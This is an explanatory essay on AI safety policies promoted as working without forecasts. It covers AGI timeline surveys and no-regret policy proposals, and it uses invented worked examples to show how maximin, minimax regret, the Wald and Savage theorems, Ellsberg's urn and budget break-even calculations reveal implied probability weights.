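# Hidden probability weights in AI safety policies that claim to need no forecast

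## Policies designed to work without a forecast

In debates over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a forecast-free policy is one whose supporters say they can justify it without estimating how likely different futures are. Governments, companies and research institutes have proposed many such policies, including public money for research on AI risks, a duty on developers to report accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattacks, and promises to add safeguards once a system shows some dangerous ability. The proposals vary widely in cost and ambition, but their supporters agree that a government can make good policy before anyone has settled when very capable AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

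That view appeals to policymakers because the experts they would consult disagree so widely about timelines, their estimates of when AI of a stated, very high capability will arrive. Timelines affect almost every choice in the field. An official who expects such AI in two years has little use for a research programme that needs ten, while one who expects it around 2050 has time to let courts, insurers and standards bodies learn from experience, and may see an emergency law as a waste. A policy that required these two officials to agree might not be adopted before the AI arrived.

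### How far apart the forecasts are

Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across the range of mental work. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records. The experts' median estimate for AGI's arrival was 2050, counting only futures in which it arrives before 2100. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a comparison of AGI forecasts, the institute defined AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

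The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts different events. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo put his median for an "Automated Coder" at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and clarified that, from then on, each date assumes AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

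On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all of them now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecasts because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought an error was very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

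The 2050 and 2027 dates are therefore for different events. AI could replace the researchers inside a few AI companies years before it outdid most professionals in nearly all office work at a bounded price, and the AI Futures dates also assume that nobody acts to slow AI development. But the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much more similar to the institute's event, and in April it moved that date about a year and a half earlier as well. Some forecasters leave the event undefined. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and, as Lee points out, gave no definition that would let anyone score it.

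Individual views also change quickly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI might be two to three years away. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, 3.9% said nobody can build it, and 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the survey defined AGI more loosely than the Forecasting Research Institute did, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain the spread.

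Estimates of danger differ at least as much. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology answered 60 to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group declined to estimate because too little is known. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That figure comes from interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's summary of Christiano's view, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul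 Christiano* (thezvi, 2026).

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores the forecasts of several groups, and Todd's own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. This record could be read as a reason to favour shorter timelines, or as a reason to distrust any policy that fails when a date is wrong. Mowshowitz leans towards the second reading. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (published as thezvi), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, and equally bad if it assumes that the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback.

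### The vocabulary of choosing without probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible outcomes are. Roulette does not involve deep uncertainty, because everybody agrees on the chances even though nobody knows where the ball will land. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, a philosopher's guide to the field, applies the term more widely, to cases where people also lack complete information about their options, what those options would lead to, or how good the results would be.

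Suppose a village committee must book a site in January for a fair in July. Its members cannot agree on how likely rain is, because some trust the old records and others think summers have changed. They can use an open field, put a marquee on the field, or hire the school hall. A scenario is a description of a possible future used to test a plan, and the two scenarios here are a dry day and a wet day. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

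| Option | Dry day | Wet day | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Marquee | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| School hall | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. On a dry day the hall scores 6 where the field would have scored 10, so its regret is 4. On a wet day its regret is zero, because no option scores higher.

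If the members agreed on a probability of rain, they could follow standard decision theory, weighting each score by the probability of its scenario and choosing the option with the highest average. Without an agreed probability, they need another rule. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, here the hall. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, here the marquee. Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one, and robust satisficing means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of scenarios. If the committee counts a score of 5 as good enough, the marquee and the hall pass whether or not it rains, but the field fails in the rain. An option is robust, in the ordinary sense, if it still does acceptably when the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong.

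No one on the committee had to estimate the chance of rain to apply these rules, so the rules appeal to people who have been arguing about that chance for years.

### From water supply to AI

Robust Decision Making turned this idea into a working tool of policy analysis. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND, an American research organisation, and set it out in 2003 in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The analyst starts with a proposed policy, whereas a traditional analyst first predicts the future and then looks for a policy that suits it. Before anyone discusses probabilities, the analyst uses a computer model to test the policy in thousands of futures, each with different assumptions, and searches the results for clusters of futures in which the policy misses its goal. Policymakers can then repair the policy or ask whether those futures are plausible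 enough to worry about.

Helgeson describes a simplified case, taken from a 2012 study by Brown and colleagues, that shows the same reversal on a small scale. Planners for the Boston area wanted to know whether a changing climate required them to expand the reservoirs. They first set a goal that the system should have a 95% chance of meeting the whole demand for water in any given year. A model then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would push the existing reservoirs below that mark, which divided all possible climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough. Scientists had to judge only how likely the first group was, whereas the usual method would have required a detailed regional forecast. One drawback is that "too dry" lumps slight shortfalls together with severe ones. The method also still requires a judgment of likelihood, though a simpler one made later in the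 process.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert still defends the approach on grounds that go beyond accuracy. He observes that the usual tools for bringing expert knowledge into policy rely on predictions, which he argues can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions when the world is complex and deeply uncertain. He would have experts use several models at once, expect surprises, and work out robust solutions with the people who must live with them. He thinks this could repair the broken conversation among experts, decision makers and the public. A policymaker could accept his argument about knowledge without his argument about politics, or the reverse.

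### The main designs in AI policy

Writers on AI policy have borrowed this tradition's vocabulary more readily than its simulations. The term they borrow most often is "no-regret measure", which means a measure said to be worth taking however AI develops. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known list of these in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and offer this as the median outcome without putting numbers on it. They recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, and sort proposals for doing so into four categories.

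Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe as a basis for policy, and prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their key assumptions fail. They describe four categories of policy. The first is the general resilience of society, which includes protecting the free press and equitable labour markets. The second contains the prerequisites for effective defence: research funding, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public knowledge about AI. The third includes early warning systems, defences against risks that researchers have already identified, incentives for software developers and other defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and mandatory reporting of harmful events. Narayanan and Kapoor call these three categories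 "no regret" and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on them. They do not say the same of the fourth, which includes open releases of AI models.

In the technical sense, a measure has zero regret only if no alternative would have done better in any scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor make the weaker claim that each measure will help whatever happens. A measure could do that and still help less in some scenarios than another use of the same resources.

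RAND researchers have applied the idea to national strategy. In 2025, when RAND began its series on AGI, its *On the Geopolitics of AGI* called human-level AI a technically credible possibility and said that being unprepared for it, "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives", was an unacceptable risk. That November, Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025) surveyed existing strategy documents, set out six archetypal national strategies and ended with several no-regret steps that could serve as the foundations of a full strategy. It treats the ultimate shape of the transition as uncertain, but suggests that AI's effect on the balance of national power may take longer to appear than some enthusiasts claim, which is a mild view about timing.

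*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes the most explicit design of this kind. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race between states, each convinced that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They model their strategy on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, build the means to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep its long-term options open, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. The aim is to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes".

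The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, tested more than forty possible policies against five futures: progress levels off, a few firms dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate after a scare, or AI systems automate their own development. Seven staff members scored each policy for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five futures. *AI Preparedness* presents the twenty policies CFG kept, which range from AI-powered cyber defence to a unified European capital market. CFG says it aims to prepare Europe rather than to forecast. The report acknowledges that staff used their own judgment where Robust Decision Making would use a model. It also notes that a policy can matter more in some futures than in others. CFG considers a unified capital market critical if a few firms dominate, but less urgent if progress levels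 off.

If-then commitments rely on tests of actual AI systems instead of a prediction about when a dangerous ability will appear. A company or government promises to take a specific step if a system reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers the required response. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have published safety frameworks with commitments of this form. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year and someone who expects it never to appear can both agree to such a commitment, since the second person believes they will never have to act on it.

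Whichever design a government prefers, somebody still has to decide how much money it gets, which futures to consider, and how capable a system must be before a commitment takes effect. These decisions are easy to overlook because they come before or after the analysis. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recommends resilience to AI accidents as a hedge across four hypothetical futures. He chose futures in which AI always brings sizable benefits and only the type and scale of the risks vary, and he advises readers to assume that such accidents are inevitable. He gives reasons for both choices, and they may be sensible, but an analyst who thought large benefits unlikely, or accidents rare, would have drawn up a different list. Budgets and thresholds also depend on such judgments. If the people who set them have not consulted an estimate of how likely the various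 futures are, the basis for their decisions is unclear.

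## How a choice implies a probability

When a person who hates getting wet leaves home without the umbrella by her door, her choice makes sense only if rain is unlikely, whether or not she thought about the weather. Economists and statisticians can reason about policies in the same way, by asking how likely each future would have to be for the chosen policy to be the best one available. The answer, usually a range, is the policy's implied probability.

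Anyone can calculate the probability a choice implies without asking what the chooser believed. This makes the method useful for examining policies that claim to need no forecast, but people can easily conclude too much from it. Showing that a choice fits certain probabilities does not show that the chooser believes them, or that the chooser ought to assign probabilities at all.

### An invented choice between three AI policies

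Suppose a government must choose an AI policy now, without knowing whether very capable AI will arrive after a short, medium or long time. The example and all its numbers are invented. The government has three options. Watch means monitoring the technology and spending almost nothing. Build means paying steadily for inspectors, safety research and cyber defences. Emergency means immediately passing laws that sharply restrict AI development. Each policy's loss in a scenario, measured in points, combines the harm from AI with the cost of the policy, so lower is better.

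| Option | Loss: short | Loss: medium | Loss: long | Regret: short | Regret: medium | Regret: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 100 | 40 | 2 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Build | 60 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Emergency | 30 | 25 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 38 |

Emergency has the smallest loss if AI comes soon, Build if it takes a medium time, and Watch if it takes a long time. In that last case, the emergency laws would have held back a useful technology for years without benefit. A policy's regret in each scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss in that scenario (30 for soon, 20 for medium and 2 for long).

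An official who follows maximin chooses Emergency, whose worst loss is 40, compared with 60 for Build and 100 for Watch. An official who follows minimax regret chooses Build, whose largest regret is 30, compared with 38 for Emergency and 70 for Watch. Both officials use the same table and neither states a probability, yet the first recommends emergency laws and the second a spending programme.

### The forecasts that justify each option

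The arithmetic is easiest with two scenarios, so leave the medium case aside and let p be the probability of the short case. The long case then has probability 1 − p. Weighting each loss by its probability gives the expected loss of each option:

- Watch: 100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 98p
- Build: 60p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 52p
- Emergency: 30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 10p

Build has a lower expected loss than Watch if p, the probability of the short case, is above 6/46, or 13%, because Build's loss is 40 points lower in the short case and only 6 points higher in the long one. Build also has a lower expected loss than Emergency if p is below 32/62, or 52%, because Emergency's loss is 30 points lower than Build's in the short case but 32 points higher in the long one. So Watch is best if p is below 13%, Build is best between 13% and 52%, and Emergency is best above 52%.

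The width of that range partly supports the case for forecast-free policies. Two people who put the probability of the short case at 15% and 50% disagree sharply about AI, but if they accept the losses in the table, both should choose Build, so they can agree on a policy without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who puts the probability at 5%, however, should choose Watch. Emergency suits only people who think the short case is more likely than not, and the official who chose it by maximin has never said that she believes this.

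Restoring the medium case turns the range into an area on a map of three probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.

### The odds behind minimax regret

Minimax regret gives exact odds for choosing each option if the government can also choose by lottery. Suppose a lottery gives Build a 61% chance and Emergency a 39% chance. The government's average regret is then 18.4 points in both the short and long cases, and about 2 points in the medium case. No other lottery over the three options has a lower maximum average regret, while choosing Build outright risks a regret of 30 points.

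Statisticians find the best lottery by imagining a game between the government and an opponent called Nature. The government chooses the lottery, and Nature chooses the probability of each scenario to make the average regret as large as possible. Nature gives the medium case no probability, because Build has no regret there and Emergency has only 5. It does best by giving the short case a probability of 32/62, or 52%, and the long case 48%. Build and Emergency then have the same expected regret.

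Odds of this kind are called a least favourable prior, where a prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing any evidence. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain that the minimax regret rule is also the best rule for anyone who believes the least favourable prior and wants the lowest expected loss. *When is statistical evidence strong enough* (2026), a paper on how to value data collection, makes the same point about its own minimax rule. A government that follows minimax regret and draws lots therefore acts as if its forecast were 52% short, 0% medium and 48% long.

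Few officials would endorse that forecast, since it treats the medium case as impossible. It also depends on things that shouldn't affect a belief about when AI will arrive, such as which policies parliament allows. If parliament rules out emergency laws, the government can only choose between Watch and Build. Build then has the smallest loss in the short case, so Watch's regrets become 40, 20 and 0, and Build's become 0, 0 and 6. Solving the game again lowers the implied probability of the short case from 52% to 6/46, or 13%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Lim and Park note that a least favourable prior depends on the options available and on the rule the chooser follows, and that there may be more than one.

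The odds don't determine the advice. If the government chooses its lottery by maximin instead, Nature's best odds in this example are again 52% and 48%, but the best lottery gives Build a 16% chance and Emergency 84%. Build and Emergency tie at those odds, so someone who believed the odds would be equally happy with either lottery.

### Wald's theorem and its conditions

The link between cautious rules and probabilities extends well beyond this example. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, studied the class of decision procedures that are each best for some set of starting probabilities. He proved that, "under some weak conditions", for any procedure outside this class there is one inside it that does at least as well whatever the truth is. This result became known as the complete class theorem. One option dominates another if it does at least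 as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Roughly, the theorem means that anyone who avoids dominated options will make a choice that some forecast would justify.

*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a modern version for a finite list of scenarios. Every undominated option is the best choice for at least one set of probabilities if the losses are finite, the chooser can pick options at random, and a technical condition called compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that options can't get better and better towards a limit that is not itself available.

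A graph shows why, with the loss in the short case on the horizontal axis and the loss in the long case on the vertical axis. Emergency is the point (30, 40), Build is (60, 8) and Watch is (100, 2). Lotteries over these options fill the triangle between the three points, and the undominated choices lie along its lower-left edge, which runs from Emergency through Build to Watch. A line can touch the triangle at Build so that the whole triangle lies on or above it. The line's slope gives the number of points lost in the long case that offset one point lost in the short case, and each slope corresponds to one pair of probabilities. The line can pivot around Build until it lies along the side towards Emergency, where the probability of the short case is 52%, or along the side towards Watch, where it is 13%. If the edge had no corner at Build, only one pair of probabilities would fit.

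In general, the theorem guarantees only that some probabilities fit, and some of them may be zero. Polson and Zantedeschi warn that a choice can then be best for those probabilities and still be a bad one. Suppose a careless version of Build has losses of 60, 35 and 8. It is as good as Build for somebody who gives the medium case no chance, but Build dominates it because Build loses 15 fewer points in that case. A best choice is guaranteed to be undominated only when every scenario has some probability.

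*On Experiments* (2025) therefore goes too far in calling the choice of an undominated rule "equivalent" to picking a prior. Build fits every prior between 13% and 52%, and the careless version of Build fits a prior even though it is dominated. The theorem also needs stronger assumptions when there are infinitely many possible futures. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), which reviews the early results, Wald assumed that the set of possible truths was compact and that losses varied smoothly in a strong sense. AI policy exercises usually work with a handful of scenarios and options, which is closer to the finite case in Wald and Wolfowitz's *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951).

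It may also be easy for a policy to fit some forecast. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices between medical or social treatments when the data can't fully settle which one works better. In ordinary treatment problems, every rule is dominated except those that adopt the treatment when the evidence passes some cut-off. In the harder problems the paper examines, no rule is dominated, however eccentric. If AI policy resembles those problems, a government learns very little about whether a policy is good by showing that it fits some probabilities.

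### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started with a person's preferences between all possible courses of action, including hypothetical bets, and assumed nothing in advance about probabilities or values. Wald's theorem, by contrast, takes the losses as given and concerns what could justify a single choice. Savage proposed seven postulates for a reasonable person's preferences. One requires her to be able to rank any two courses of action, and to do so consistently. Another, the core of what he called the sure-thing principle, says that if two options give the same result when some event occurs, her preference between them should not depend on what that result is.

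Savage proved in his representation theorem that if someone's preferences obey all seven postulates, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of values, for which she always prefers the option with the highest expected value. The theorem gives a single probability where the table gave a range from 13% to 52%, but it needs far more information. A government that chooses Build reveals only that it prefers Build to two other policies. To apply the theorem, an analyst would also need to know how the government ranks countless policies and bets that nobody has offered it.

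### A choice that no forecast justifies

A fourth option, Compromise, combines milder emergency laws with a smaller building programme and has losses of 50, 30 and 30. It isn't the best option in any scenario, so adding it leaves the regrets of the other three unchanged. Its regrets are 20, 10 and 28. The largest is smaller than Build's largest regret of 30, so Compromise becomes the minimax regret choice, while Emergency remains the maximin choice.

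No single option beats Compromise in every scenario, since Watch and Build do worse in the short case and Emergency does worse in the long one. But if the government tossed a coin between Build and Emergency, its average losses would be 45, 22.5 and 24, which are lower than those of Compromise in every scenario. So for any set of probabilities, Build, Emergency or both must have a lower expected loss than Compromise. If the medium case is ruled out, for example, Build does better than Compromise whenever the short case has a probability below 69%, and Emergency does better whenever that probability is above 33%.

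An official who applied a respectable rule to a table of four options would recommend a policy that no set of probabilities makes best, so not every policy hides a probability.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) describes a choice with the same structure. One urn contains 49 white and 51 black balls, and a second contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A player can bet on white from the first urn, or on either colour from the second, for the same prize. Betting on the first urn gives her a 49% chance of winning. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second gives her a 50% chance whatever the mix, so a cautious player who chooses the first urn because its odds are known might be surprised to learn that she has lowered her chance of winning. The paper credits this observation to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1961.

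These arguments depend on the coin. According to *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017), a person who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if she were maximising expected value, even if her preferences are of another kind. This holds for Wald's own minimax rule. But a minister who told parliament that she had tossed a coin between a spending programme and emergency laws would soon lose her job, and she might have good reasons to refuse the coin anyway. The averages describe her position before the toss. If the coin picks Build and AI arrives soon, the country loses 60 points, where Compromise would have lost 50. A government that rejects lotteries can choose Compromise without violating dominance among the options it actually has, and Wald's theorem then no longer applies.

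Someone who thinks in probabilities could answer that the coin is only a device for the proof. On every forecast, either Build or Emergency is better than Compromise, so anyone with a forecast should reject Compromise. But an official under deep uncertainty, who cannot say whether the short case has a 10% or an 80% chance, knows that one of them is better than Compromise but not which one. Whether she should choose Compromise depends on whether she cares about average losses across possible futures or about limiting the damage in whichever future arrives.

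Greinecker and Kuzmics also identify a setting where nobody needs a lottery. An investor can leave a limit order, a standing instruction to buy or sell a certain amount at each possible price. They prove that if no forecast would justify a limit order, some other single order does better in every state of the world. Investors can choose from a huge number of conditional plans, and one of them can replace the lottery. A government choosing between four packages has far fewer options, though it moves closer to the investor's position if it can attach many detailed conditions to its policy.

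### Ellsberg's urn and cautious choosers

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, attacked the idea that sensible people act on probabilities. He asked people to imagine drawing a ball from an urn of 90, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. They first chose whether to bet on red or on black, with a $100 prize for winning. They then chose, for the same prize, whether to bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". The most common answers were red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

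No set of probabilities fits these answers. Preferring red to black means that red seems more likely than black. Yellow wins under both bets in the second choice, so preferring black or yellow there means that black seems more likely than red. This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle. According to Ellsberg, several leading theorists kept to their answers after thinking them over, and Savage had been among them. People often answer this way in the laboratory too. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites Oechssler and Roomets's review of 40 studies, in which slightly more than half of the participants avoided the bets with unknown odds.

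Plain maximin does not explain these answers, because each of the four bets could pay nothing. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proposes a rule that does. The chooser has a set of priors, works out the expected value of each option under every prior, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. With the urn, her set might include every mix from no black balls to 60. Red always wins a third of the time, but black might never win. Red or yellow wins at least a third of the time, and black or yellow wins two thirds of the time whatever the mix. She therefore gives the common answers. She assumed there were no black balls when she judged the bet on black, and 60 of them when she judged the bet on red or yellow, so no single set of probabilities for the colours can describe her choices.

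The same rule can mislead an observer of AI policy. With the three original options and no medium case, a minister might think the chance of the short case is somewhere between 20% and 60% and be unable to narrow it down. At worst, her expected loss is 60.8 for Watch, 39.2 for Build and 38 for Emergency, so she chooses Emergency. An analyst working backwards from her choice would infer a probability above 52%. The arithmetic is correct, because only those probabilities would make Emergency best for someone with a single forecast. But the minister doesn't think the short case is more likely than not, and if she had been forced to use the midpoint of her range, 40%, she would have chosen Build.

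### Whether the chooser believes the probabilities

A theorem about choices can't establish what the chooser was thinking. Nehring (2016) makes this point about representation theorems in general. He says their official purpose is to redescribe a class of behaviour compactly, not to explain it. The mathematics often suggests a psychological story, but it doesn't show that the story is true. A government that chose Build may have followed a forecast, copied a neighbouring country or settled an argument between two departments, and all three explanations fit the same range of probabilities.

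Economists who work with robust policies often deliberately separate beliefs from implied probabilities. In *Beyond Risk*, a talk on climate economics, Hansen (2026) describes planning as a contest between a planner seeking the best policy and an imaginary opponent who shifts the probabilities against the planner. The opponent incurs a penalty for moving them too far from the planner's baseline forecast. The result is a worst-case probability distribution that Hansen says is "not intended to be the beliefs of the policy maker". He nevertheless uses it to calculate the value of a little more research or a little less warming. These probabilities can therefore have a large influence on government spending even if the policy maker doesn't believe them.

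The statisticians' methods also separate a minimax regret rule's least favourable prior from the prior researchers actually hold. *When is statistical evidence strong enough* considers researchers who want to combine a minimax regret rule with their own prior. They choose a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the minimax regret rule and 1 gives the best rule for their prior. The weight would have no purpose if the two priors were the same thing.

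Lim and Park use the least favourable prior to test whether a rule remains credible once evidence comes in. If a government commits in advance to following a minimax rule, its response to each piece of evidence must be one that someone who started from that prior could also choose. If the prior gives the medium case a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies the starting probability. Lim and Park argue that in many realistic settings reasonable researchers would want to depart from the rule after seeing the data. A government that did so would show that it had never believed the prior.

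### Whether the chooser ought to have probabilities

Savage presented his postulates as standards that a reasonable person would want to meet, not as a description of how everybody behaves, and invited readers to ask themselves whether they tried to. On this view, an official who violates them has made a mistake, and one who obeys them has probabilities even if she doesn't want them. Ellsberg argued that some people examine their violations carefully and stand by them, so Savage's own test does not always support the postulates. Ellsberg's doctoral thesis also showed that someone can hold beliefs as ranges, such as 20% to 60%, and still be coherent in the sense that no set of bets she accepts is certain to lose her money.

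Wald's theorem supports a weaker duty to avoid any option that another option or lottery beats in every case. An official can meet this duty by choosing Build without deciding between 15% and 50%.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) says that choosing by probabilities may be compelling if the chooser has a credible prior. If the chooser has none, it recommends looking at regret, because a rule with small maximum regret performs close to the best in every state of the world. It traces minimax regret to a 1951 paper by Savage, whose book three years later made him the leading advocate of personal probability. Whether AI policymakers should use probabilities then depends on whether any forecast of advanced AI is credible enough, which forecasters also disagree about.

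Both sides could accept that an official who recommends Build should be able to say whether she thinks the probability of the short case is above or below 52%, and above or below 13%. She doesn't need an exact forecast to do this. If she has no view on either question, she has no basis for saying that Build is better than Watch or Emergency on average, though she may still prefer it because it limits her regret.

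### Values are part of the calculation

Every percentage so far depends on the losses in the table, and people disagree about those too. Suppose one minister accepts the table, thinks the short case has a 45% chance, and chooses Build. A colleague puts the chance at only 10%, but he thinks the table understates irreversible harm, so he doubles all the losses in the short case. With his losses, Build is best anywhere between 7% and 35%, so he also chooses Build. An observer who applies the original table to both votes will conclude that both ministers put the chance between 13% and 52%, which is wrong for the second.

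A choice alone can't show whether someone considers a scenario likely or considers its losses large, because doubling the losses in a scenario has the same effect on the ranking of options as doubling its odds. Savage obtained unique probabilities only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whichever future it occurs in. Attitudes to risk create a similar ambiguity. Greinecker and Kuzmics note that, under certain assumptions, an investor who trades cautiously because the odds are unknown looks just like one who accepts the odds but is much more afraid of losses. Anyone who reports the implied probability of an AI policy therefore has to report the losses it assumes, because a critic can always reject the losses and keep the forecast.

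## What a budget implies about risk

Budgets are a good place to start working backwards, because a government has already stated one side of the comparison in money. Suppose a safety measure costs C a year and guards against a disaster that would cause a loss of L. The measure averts a share r of that loss, either by making the disaster less likely or by limiting the damage. If the disaster has a probability p of happening in any given year, the measure saves prL a year on average. It pays for itself if

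p > C/(rL)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, the probability of harm at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost.

### One budget, many forecasts

A hypothetical programme costs $1 billion a year and guards against an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If it averts 1% of the loss, it saves $100 billion in the year the disaster happens, so it breaks even if the annual chance of disaster is 1%. If it averts 10%, it saves $1 trillion and breaks even at an annual chance of 0.1%. Forecasters usually give a probability for a decade or a century, and a 1% chance every year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

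The budget therefore implies only that the product of probability and effectiveness is at least 0.01% a year in this case. An official who thinks disaster fairly likely and safety research nearly useless can support the same $1 billion as one who thinks disaster unlikely and the research very effective. Officials can oppose it for opposite reasons too, either because they expect no disaster or because they expect one that no programme could prevent. People can also dispute L, as the ministers who disagreed about irreversible harm did.

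Breaking even also means only that the programme is better than nothing. A government that thinks its budget is the right size believes that the last dollar was worth spending and the next one would not be. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best information security budget is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. By that result, anyone who considers a $1 billion budget optimal must expect losses of at least $2.7 billion a year. With a $10 trillion disaster, that is a probability of at least 0.027% a year, whatever the value of r. The 37% is a rough guide here, because spending on AI safety may not work like spending on information security.

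### Jones's estimate of the right budget

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best budget instead of the smallest risk that would justify a given one. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everybody. The risk arrives at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the main case. If the person spends x, the remaining risk is

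δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. The person keeps spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. In the main case, this person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at 50%. To set α, he assumes that spending one whole year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, would remove half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, the figure that US agencies routinely use for safety rules. The draft of March 2025 gives these results:

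| Change to the main case | Best spending, % of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly because low risk coincided with ineffective spending. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%. The averages therefore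 depend on the assumed range of risks, which is itself a forecast.

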